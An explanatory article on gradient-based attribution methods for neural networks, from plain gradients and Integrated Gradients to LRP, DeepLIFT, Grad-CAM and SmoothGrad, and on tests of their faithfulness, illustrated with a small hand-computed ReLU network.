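# Gradient-based attribution in neural networks, and what changes when gradients are restricted to a sub-network

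## Attributions, sub-networks and tests of faithfulness

Gradient-based attribution is a way of explaining one output of a neural network in terms of the input that produced it. A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. The gradient of the output is the list of rates at which it would change if each input value changed by a tiny amount. An attribution method converts these rates into one score for each input feature, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a text. People usually draw the scores for an image as a picture of the same size, called a saliency map. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, describe attribution as assigning credit or blame to the input features.

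Most of these methods propagate the gradient backward from the output through the whole network, which is called full-network attribution. Others propagate it only through a sub-network, a chosen subset of the neurons or connections that still links input to output (some papers call it a pathway). Only part of a large network may matter to any one output, so restricting the gradient to that critical part might give a cleaner account of the input. To judge this idea, researchers need to define what makes a sub-network critical and check that the new attribution is better than the ordinary one, and the check has proved surprisingly hard.

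### What an attribution is about

An attribution is specific to one output as well as to one input. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a standard image classifier a photograph of two birds. It detected a bird with certainty but also gave "person" a probability of 39%. The attribution map for "person" differed from the map for "bird" and placed most of the evidence for "person" in the bird on the left. These maps were made by randomly masking parts of the picture, without gradients, but the same point applies to gradient-based attribution. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the attribution for a chosen output of a network with N input values as a list of N numbers, one for each input value's contribution to that output. A number is positive if the feature raised the output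 and negative if it lowered it.

An attribution explains a particular answer, not what matters on average. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) note that wheels and handlebars distinguish bicycles from most other things, but cannot explain a correct answer for a photograph in which both are hidden. That answer must depend on something else, perhaps the cyclist.

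### A network small enough to compute by hand

Each neuron multiplies the activations of the neurons below it by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The sum is called the pre-activation, and the output of the ReLU is the activation. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small set of weights across an image, a neuron is one position in one channel of a layer.

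The following network has two inputs, four hidden neurons and no biases:

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
- g2 = ReLU(h1 − 3·h2)
- y = g1 + 0.5·g2

For the input x = (2, 1), the first layer gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. In the second layer, g1 = 2 + 1 = 3, and the pre-activation of g2 is 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is y = 3 + 0.5·0 = 3.

At this input g2 is a dead neuron, meaning that its activation is zero here, though it may be active for another input. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) interprets activations in ReLU networks as detectors. In this account, a positive activation encodes a feature that exists in the input, a zero activation encodes the feature's absence, and a dead neuron contributes nothing to the output. This interpretation fits g2 at (2, 1) reasonably well.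 Its weakness is that g2 is inactive only because h2 suppresses it, so a change to h2 can activate g2.

### The gradient as a sum over routes

The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. Since y = g1 + 0.5·g2, the derivative of y is 1 with respect to g1 and 0.5 with respect to g2. Passing back through a ReLU multiplies the gradient by the ReLU's slope, which is 1 if the neuron's pre-activation was positive and 0 otherwise. The pre-activation was positive at g1 but not at g2, so the gradient stays 1 at g1 and becomes 0 at g2. The first-layer neurons h1 and h2 each receive 1·1 = 1 from g1 and nothing from g2. Both are active, so the gradient of y with respect to the input is (1, 1).

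There is another way to reach the same numbers, and every method of restricting gradients depends on it. As Ancona and colleagues write out, the gradient of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the routes that connect the two. Each route adds the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the nonlinearities along it. The small network has four routes:

| Route | Product of weights | Slopes at (2, 1) | Share of the gradient |
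|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → g1 → y | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 | all 1 | 1 |
| x1 → h1 → g2 → y | 1 · 1 · 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 at g2 | 0 |
| x2 → h2 → g1 → y | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 | all 1 | 1 |
| x2 → h2 → g2 → y | 1 · (−3) · 0.5 = −1.5 | 0 at g2 | 0 |

In practice, nobody computes a gradient by listing routes, because a network with three fully connected hidden layers of 100 neurons each has a million routes from a single input value. The backward pass computes the sum efficiently by adding up the signals arriving at each neuron before passing the total to the previous layer. The list still helps define a restricted gradient, which counts only the routes inside a chosen sub-network. If the sub-network consists of h1 and g1, only one route remains and the restricted gradient is (1, 0).

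The list also shows that an ordinary gradient is already selective, since an inactive neuron closes every route through it. That selection can change abruptly. If x2 stays at 1 and x1 rises past 3, the pre-activation of g2 turns positive, both closed routes open, and the gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (1.5, −0.5). A small increase in x2 now lowers the output instead of raising it, although the weights haven't changed. Samek and colleagues trace the strongly local character of gradient maps to this on-off multiplication at each ReLU.

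### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in a feature would change the output. People who ask for an explanation often want the feature's contribution instead, which is how much its presence affected the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example about money. Suppose the capital a person will have in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second. If the person invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first and $10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses the ranking by sensitivity, and both rankings are correct because they measure different things.

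In a linear model like this one the contribution is simply the sensitivity times the amount, and there is nothing further to argue about. Networks with ReLUs are less obliging. Multiplying the gradient of the small network by its input gives (2, 1). One can also measure contribution directly by ablation: remove a feature, run the network again and see how far the output falls. Taking zero to stand for a removed feature, the results are these:

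| Input | h1 | h2 | g1 | g2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), intact | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1), x1 removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0), x2 removed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 0), both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing x1 lowers the output by 2, as the product of gradient and input predicted. Removing x2 leaves the output unchanged, even though the gradient with respect to x2 is 1, because that gradient is accurate only for small changes in x2. As x2 falls from 1, the output falls at first, reaching about 2.67 when x2 is two thirds. Below that point g2 becomes active, and the output rises back to 3.

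Worse, no pair of scores can account for the whole table, because the single removals require scores of 2 and 0, while the double removal requires scores that sum to 3. Ancona and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for five common attribution methods. Their condition is that, for every set of features, the scores sum to the change in output when the set is removed. All five methods meet this condition only when the model behaves linearly, because one score per feature cannot represent interactions. Many methods therefore require only that the scores of all the features sum to the output minus the output at a baseline, an input that represents the absence of every feature. This property is called completeness. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores (2, 1) satisfy completeness here, but the scores (2, 0) do not.

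The baseline is also a choice. Zero is natural for the toy network. In an image, however, zero usually means black, and Khakzar and colleagues point out that a black pixel does not necessarily mean that a feature is missing.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

When two methods give different attributions for the same output, such as (2, 1) and (2, 0), most researchers want the more faithful one, meaning the one that better reflects what the network actually used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It treats an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case, because someone may act on it.

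For some years researchers judged saliency maps largely by looking at them, or by measuring how well the bright areas matched a person's outline of the object. Such agreement cannot test faithfulness, because the network may not work as the person does. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier might recognise a car partly from the road, and an attribution that correctly highlights the road would then score worse for including pixels outside the car's outline. Samek and colleagues note that a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks strokes on the left, so a faithful map may have to highlight blank paper. A map can also look convincing because it traces an object's outline, whether or not it has anything to do with the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed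 filter that marks outlines and uses neither a trained model nor training data. For some methods, the two looked strikingly alike.

Trained networks of any substantial size have no set of correct attributions to compare a method's results against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers instead use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of such tests can vary across tasks and models, and describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem.

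### Deletion and insertion

The most widely used tests change the input and measure the effect on the output. Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the attribution map is good, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a larger area is better. Samek and colleagues had earlier used a test similar to deletion, in which they replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels in order of relevance and averaged the drop in the class score over all steps.

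On the small network, both tests give a better score to ranking x1 above x2. Deleting x1 and then x2 takes the output through 3, 1 and 0, while the opposite order gives 3, 3 and 0. If the horizontal axis is the fraction of features removed and straight lines join the points, the areas are 1.25 and 2.25, and a smaller area is better. For insertion, a larger area is better. Inserting x1 first gives 0, 3 and 3, an area of 2.25, against 1.25 for inserting x2 first. Some evaluations combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its measure. The tests remain standard. For example, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use them as the working definition of a faithful map in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*.

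The main weakness of tests that remove pixels is that an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because evidence was lost or because the image looks strange. Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. They took ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still in the images, and the original network failed because they looked different from its training data.

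Scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. A constant colour creates edges, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that inserting an oval region into a plain canvas may lead a classifier to answer "balloon". They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion, but a constant value for deletion, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Samek and colleagues compared four replacements on photographs of scenes and found that blurring removed almost no information, constant values removed little, and random colours worked much better. The same map can therefore get different scores under different replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports results under two replacements, which seems a reasonable minimum.

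Another difficulty, especially important for sub-networks, is that both tests measure only the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither test checks whether the altered input produces its output through the same internal pathway as the original. In the small network, the whole output of 3 at (2, 1) comes through g1. At (2, 0) the output is still 3, but 2 comes through g1 and 1 through g2, a neuron that contributed nothing at (2, 1). The perfect insertion score for x1 alone therefore depends on a pathway that the original input did not use.

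### Removing the least relevant pixels first

One can also remove the pixels with the lowest scores first, an order Samek and colleagues call least relevant first, or LeRF. With a good map, the output should hold steady until the important pixels are removed near the end. On the small network, with x1 ranked above x2, the LeRF curve is 3, 3, 0. Khakzar and colleagues use this test and say it measures both whether the highly scored features suffice for the classification and how well a method avoids giving scores to unimportant features. *Learn to Rank* (2026) removes the most-attributed and the least-attributed regions in separate runs and tracks classification accuracy in each.

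LeRF disrupts the image less in its early steps, provided that it removes mostly background, but this makes it concentrate on that background. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes this sort of pixel perturbation as emphasizing the identification of unimportant regions. A map that separates the object from its surroundings but ranks the parts of the object badly can still keep the curve high for most of its length. LeRF also shares the other problems of deletion, including the choice of replacement value and the chance that a new internal route preserves the output, as happens in the small network when x2 is removed.

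### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed a test to deal with the strangeness of damaged images directly. They named it ROAR, for remove and retrain. It runs as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Repeat at several shares, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
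3. At each share, train new networks from scratch on the altered training images (Hooker and colleagues trained five) and measure their average accuracy on the altered test images.

The new networks were trained on images with pixels removed in this way, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. A larger fall indicates a better attribution. Hooker and colleagues also ran the procedure with random rankings and with an edge detector in place of an attribution method, because a method that does no better than these baselines provides no evidence about the model.

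A small experiment of theirs shows the benefit of retraining. They made artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy began to drop soon after removal started, which made a completely wrong ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

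Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network is different from the one whose attributions are being tested, but they argue that if accuracy falls after removal, the features were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds up, the result is harder to interpret, because the features may not have mattered or other features may have carried the same information. The test also takes a lot of compute. Khakzar and colleagues needed 105 training runs for two modest datasets and left out ImageNet for that reason. Even so, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) rates ROAR among the more defensible criteria, because ROAR explicitly controls for the shift in the data.

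That judgement needs qualifying, because the retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed regions. If a method always cuts a dog-shaped hole out of pictures of dogs, the network can recognise dogs from the hole's shape alone. Accuracy then stays high, and a good attribution receives a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this leakage is significant for popular methods on real data. It also introduced ROAD (remove and debias), a variant that skips retraining and fills the holes with estimated values. Recent evaluations such as *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) have adopted ROAD.

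Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more awkward fault in ROAR. Blurring finished attribution maps lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Yet blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network decides. Replacing each score in a map with the largest one nearby also improved the ROAR score, in 74 of 81 comparisons. The two operations improved the ROAD score in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

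The cause is probably the shape of the removed region. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another, so scattered gaps leave most of the content recoverable, while a solid gap removes it. Song and colleagues removed pixels from images in a bird species dataset in two ways that did not depend on the network. A retrained classifier reached 71% accuracy when they removed a random half of the pixels, but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area.

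They also construct an extreme example, in which an image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the label is the first pixel's color. Depending on the model, the attribution map marks either the first or the second pixel as important, each half the time. ROAR removes the marked pixel, so in half the cases the label can still be read from the image. If every map is instead processed to mark the first pixel, ROAR removes the label every time and the score improves, even though the maps no longer carry any information about the model.

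ROAR can still be useful despite this. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside its score, because otherwise it is hard to interpret a comparison between a method with blurry maps and one with fine-grained maps.

### Randomising the weights

All the tests so far alter the input, but Adebayo and colleagues proposed altering the network. Its weights hold what it has learned, so an attribution that explains the network should change when random numbers replace them. The cascading form of the test randomises the last layer, then the last two, and so on down to the first, and compares the new map at each stage with the original. The other form randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. A method fails if its map hardly changes. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on their way back through each ReLU, failed because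 its maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised.

How much change is enough depends on how one measures it. Suppose we randomise the output weights of the small network, and they change from 1 and 0.5 to −0.7 and 0.2. The product of gradient and input then changes from (2, 1) to (−1.4, −0.7), which reverses the ranking of the two features. But if we take absolute values and rescale, as people often do before drawing a map, the result is the same as before. Adebayo and colleagues found the same discrepancy in a large image classifier. For some methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and rank correlation on absolute values stayed high, while correlation with the signs included fell to zero almost immediately.

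The results of randomisation tests also depend on other details of the set-up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that how gradients behave after randomisation depends on how the random weights are drawn. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed the test on specially built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

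Passing the weight randomisation test is, by itself, weak evidence that an attribution method is faithful. A method that used the weights only to seed a random image would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did, but the map would explain nothing. The test can therefore rule out methods, but it cannot rank those that pass.

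## How gradients through the whole network are turned into attributions

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. It is easy to define and takes little compute, but it has several defects as an account of what mattered to an output. Each of the other standard methods fixes one or two of these defects.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated gradient maps by comparison with a linear classifier. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

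S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of the class score S at I₀

The gradient then serves as the weights. Simonyan and colleagues took its absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, regardless of the number of pixels.

With a colour segmentation step added, these maps located objects with an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winner's error was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network on image labels alone, without object locations. Large gradients therefore tend to fall on the object, which is stronger evidence that the maps are plausible than that they are faithful.

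On the small network this ranks the two inputs equally, although only removing x1 changes the output.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature turns a sensitivity into an estimate of a contribution:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local attribution and the product of gradient and input a global one, because the product is relative to a baseline, here zero. Computing the product still takes one forward and one backward pass.

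The scores for the small network, (2, 1), satisfy completeness, and the same holds for every ReLU network without biases. As long as the same neurons stay active, such a network is a linear function with no constant term, so its output equals the sum of each input times its gradient.

When a ReLU network has biases, the inputs' gradient times input scores may not sum to the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10). Raising x from 9.9 to 10.1 raises the output from 0 to only 0.1, but the score for x jumps from 0 to 10.1, and the bias accounts for the remaining −10.

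Multiplying the gradient by the input also affects how a map looks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up, so if 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. An edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients contain none. Part of the sharpness that people like in these maps may therefore come from the photograph.

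### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A more serious defect remains after the multiplication. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs because the feature has already had its full effect, so small changes to it no longer affect the output.

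Removing features one at a time does not solve the problem either. Shrikumar and colleagues describe an output that equals the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so ablation gives each a score of 0, even though removing both would take the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over a straight line from a baseline b to the input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

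score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b) dα

For f at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In the two-input example, each input gets a score of 0.5.

In practice, an average over evenly spaced points replaces the integral, and each point needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. With a single point at the input itself and a zero baseline, the method reduces to gradient times input.

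On the small network, the two methods agree. The line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through the points (2α, α), where the pre-activation of g1 is 3α and that of g2 is −α. So along the whole line g1 is active, g2 is inactive and the gradient is (1, 1), which again gives scores of (2, 1). The methods agree for all ReLU networks without biases, because shrinking the input towards zero shrinks every pre-activation without changing its sign. They differ only when the network has biases or other nonlinearities, or when the baseline is something other than zero.

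### Completeness and what it leaves open

Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, because adding up a function's gradient along a path recovers the change in the function. If the computed scores don't sum to that change, the gradient was sampled at too few points. Completeness also lets people read the scores as shares of a prediction. For a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

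But completeness does not determine the baseline. On the small network, three baselines give three different answers for the same input (2, 1):

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated Gradients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | (1.25, 0.25) | 1.5 |

In the last row, g2 is active for the first half of the line and inactive for the second, so the method averages the gradients (1.5, −0.5) and (1, 1). The score of x2 is 1, 0 or 0.25 depending on the baseline, and completeness holds in every case. With the baseline (1, 1), x2 scores 0 only because it equals its baseline value.

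Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal of its own. The second condition matters because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, its content would affect the attribution. They use a black image for object recognition and all-zero word vectors for text. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline according to what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average over many shuffled copies of the sequence.

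In *A-FMI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) show attribution maps that vary strongly depending on whether the baseline is a black, white or random image. According to *FRInGe* (2026), a common way to reduce this dependence is now Expected Gradients, which averages over baselines drawn from the data. The distribution of baselines still has to be chosen.

We can also choose the path, and the choice affects the scores. Suppose we go from (0, 0) to (2, 1) by raising x1 first and then x2. The output rises by 3 and then by 0, so the scores are (3, 0). Raising x2 first gives (2, 1). Averaging the scores from the two orders gives (2.5, 0.5), known in game theory as the Shapley value. All three pairs of scores sum to 3.

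Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because of symmetry, the requirement that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. They concede that symmetry does not settle every case. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x1, whereas the Shapley value gives each input a half, and they call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective. Their original claims that Integrated Gradients is unique turned out to have counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of requirements under which it is unique within a class of methods, so the case for it now depends on how far one accepts those requirements.

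### Redistributing the output layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output value and divides it up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it. Each neuron j holds an amount of relevance Rⱼ and passes it down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its pre-activation zⱼ:

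Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ · wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron and wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two. ε-LRP adds a small constant to the denominator so that a pre-activation near zero does not produce enormous scores. Computing the scores takes only one forward and one backward pass.

At (2, 1), the output's relevance of 3 goes entirely to g1, since g2 contributed nothing. The pre-activation of g1 was 2 + 1, so h1 receives 2 and h2 receives 1, and these pass unchanged to the inputs, giving (2, 1) again. Ancona and colleagues prove that, ignoring the small constant ε, ε-LRP equals gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, so ε-LRP also has the saturation problem.

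LRP becomes a distinct method when its rule treats positive and negative contributions differently. The αβ rule divides a neuron's relevance among its positive contributors with weight α and among its negative ones with weight −β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the z⁺ rule is equivalent to Excitation Backprop, a method developed separately.

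For example, with the input (4, 1), g1 = 5 and g2 = 4 − 3 = 1, so the output is 5.5. Gradient times input and ε-LRP both give (6, −0.5), because x2 lowers the output through g2 more than it raises it through g1. The z⁺ rule assigns all of g2's relevance, 0.5, to h1, and its scores are (4.5, 1). Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, but they disagree about whether x2 raised or lowered the output.

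DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, keeps the backward pass and deals with saturation. It runs the network once on a reference input and records every neuron's activation. Then, at each nonlinearity, it replaces the slope with the ratio of two differences from the reference:

multiplier = change in the neuron's output / change in its pre-activation

The multipliers combine by a chain rule like that of ordinary gradients. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a reference of 0. The pre-activation 1 − x goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5. Passing it through the two minus signs and multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1. Integrated Gradients gave the same score, but it takes dozens of backward passes instead of one. For the neuron ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the input gets a score of 0.1, which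 equals the change in the neuron's output.

Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as an approximation to Integrated Gradients that averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately. They found that the approximation was usually good, especially for simple models, but failed on recurrent networks whose neurons multiply one another's outputs, where DeepLIFT does not even satisfy completeness. Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT's basic rule credits min(x1, x2) entirely to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues added a variant that tracks positive and negative changes separately, so both inputs can get credit.

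Sundararajan and colleagues raise a deeper objection to both LRP and DeepLIFT, which is that two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. One of their examples is this pair:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks give equal outputs for every input. At (3, 1) with a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's sensitivity to a network's internal arrangement is a fault if an attribution should describe only the function, but not if it should describe how a particular network computes its output. Restricting a gradient to a sub-network assumes the second view, because the choice of neurons only has meaning within a particular arrangement.

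### Grad-CAM: scoring regions

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer because its neurons respond to object parts but still correspond to places in the image. For each channel k, with activation Aᵏ(p) at position p, the method takes two steps:

1. Average the gradient of the class score over all positions in the channel. This gives one weight per channel, αₖ.
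2. At each position, add up the channels' activations times their weights, and replace negative totals with zero: map(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ(p)).

The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other classes too. Computing a map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For VGG-16, a standard convolutional classifier, the map has only 14 × 14 values and has to be enlarged to cover the image.

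Grad-CAM maps are coarse, but they are more specific to the class being explained. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the matching animal, while guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for both classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects on VGG-16, the localization error for the top prediction was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients.

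But the averaging in the first step can mislead. In the small network, h1 and h2 apply the same operation to neighbouring inputs, so they count as one channel with two positions. At (2, 1), the average gradient is 1 and the map is (2, 1). At (4, 1), the gradients at the two positions are 1.5 and −0.5, so the average is 0.5 and the map is (2, 0.5). The second position gets a positive score even though raising the activation there would lower the output.

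Saturation is a problem here too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues observe that a channel whose gradient has vanished gets no weight, however much it contributed, and they replace the gradients with DeepLIFT-style ratios. Many other variants also change the weights. A review of them, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), concludes that none is best in all cases and notes that the papers proposing them do not all use the same benchmark.

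### Why gradient maps look noisy

Maps of the plain gradient for a photograph look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over object and background alike. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three existing explanations, before arguing for a fourth, that irrelevant features cause the noise:

- The speckle is true. The scattered pixels really are crucial to the network's decision.
- The slope changes abruptly. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at sharp bends, so the gradient jumps between neighbouring inputs for no important reason.
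- The score is saturated. Important features have small gradients because they have already had their effect.

Saturation explains the dark parts of the object better than the bright parts of the background. Smilkov and colleagues found direct evidence of abrupt slopes by moving an image along a short line to a copy that people could not tell from the original. The classifier's answer stayed correct throughout, but the gradient with respect to a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

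The small network's gradient jumps in the same way as x1 passes 3, yet it is correct on both sides of the bend. The first two explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a gradient can accurately describe a function's local slope even when the function bends too often for that slope to be informative.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed as a remedy, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

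score of feature i = (1/n) · Σ ∂y/∂xᵢ evaluated at x + noise

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the input, so the method takes about 50 forward and backward passes. On the small network at (2, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 on each input activates g2 in about 16% of the copies. The average gradient is about (1.08, 0.76), which reflects a nearby bend that does not affect the plain gradient.

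The evidence for SmoothGrad was a visual inspection of 200 images, in which Smilkov and colleagues found its maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still describes smoothing, or grouping pixels into regions, as usually necessary to make maps readable. But the amount of noise affects the attributions as well as their readability. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies fine-grained features and that averaging over perturbed inputs suppresses them. For a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, it also shows that a pixel can be unimportant at one noise level and important at another.

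### The trade-off between smoothness and faithfulness

If the speckle is accurate, smoothing it away makes the map less faithful to the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They treat a smoothed map as the exact gradient of a different function, called a surrogate. For SmoothGrad, the surrogate is the network's output averaged over noisy inputs. Their measure, the explanation gap, is the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, summed over the data.

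Most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly. They break each map into spatial waves, from broad gradations to pixel-sized speckle, and compute the expected frequency, which is the average frequency weighted by the strength of each wave. A low value means a smooth map. Their estimate of the gap is the difference between a method's expected frequency and the plain gradient's.

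They also tested where the speckle comes from by training networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends. They used softplus, a rounded version of ReLU whose corner can be made as sharp as desired. On four image datasets, with ten training runs for each setting, sharper corners led to higher expected frequency. This is better evidence than inspecting finished networks, because they varied the bend directly. It shows that a cause of the speckle lies in the network itself, though not every speckled pixel is necessarily important to the answer.

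The measured effects of the methods, as a change in expected frequency relative to the plain gradient, were as follows:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | −0.104 | +0.007 | −0.097 |
| Convolutional, softplus | 0.202 | −0.005 | +0.003 | −0.025 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | −0.017 | −0.010 | −0.130 |
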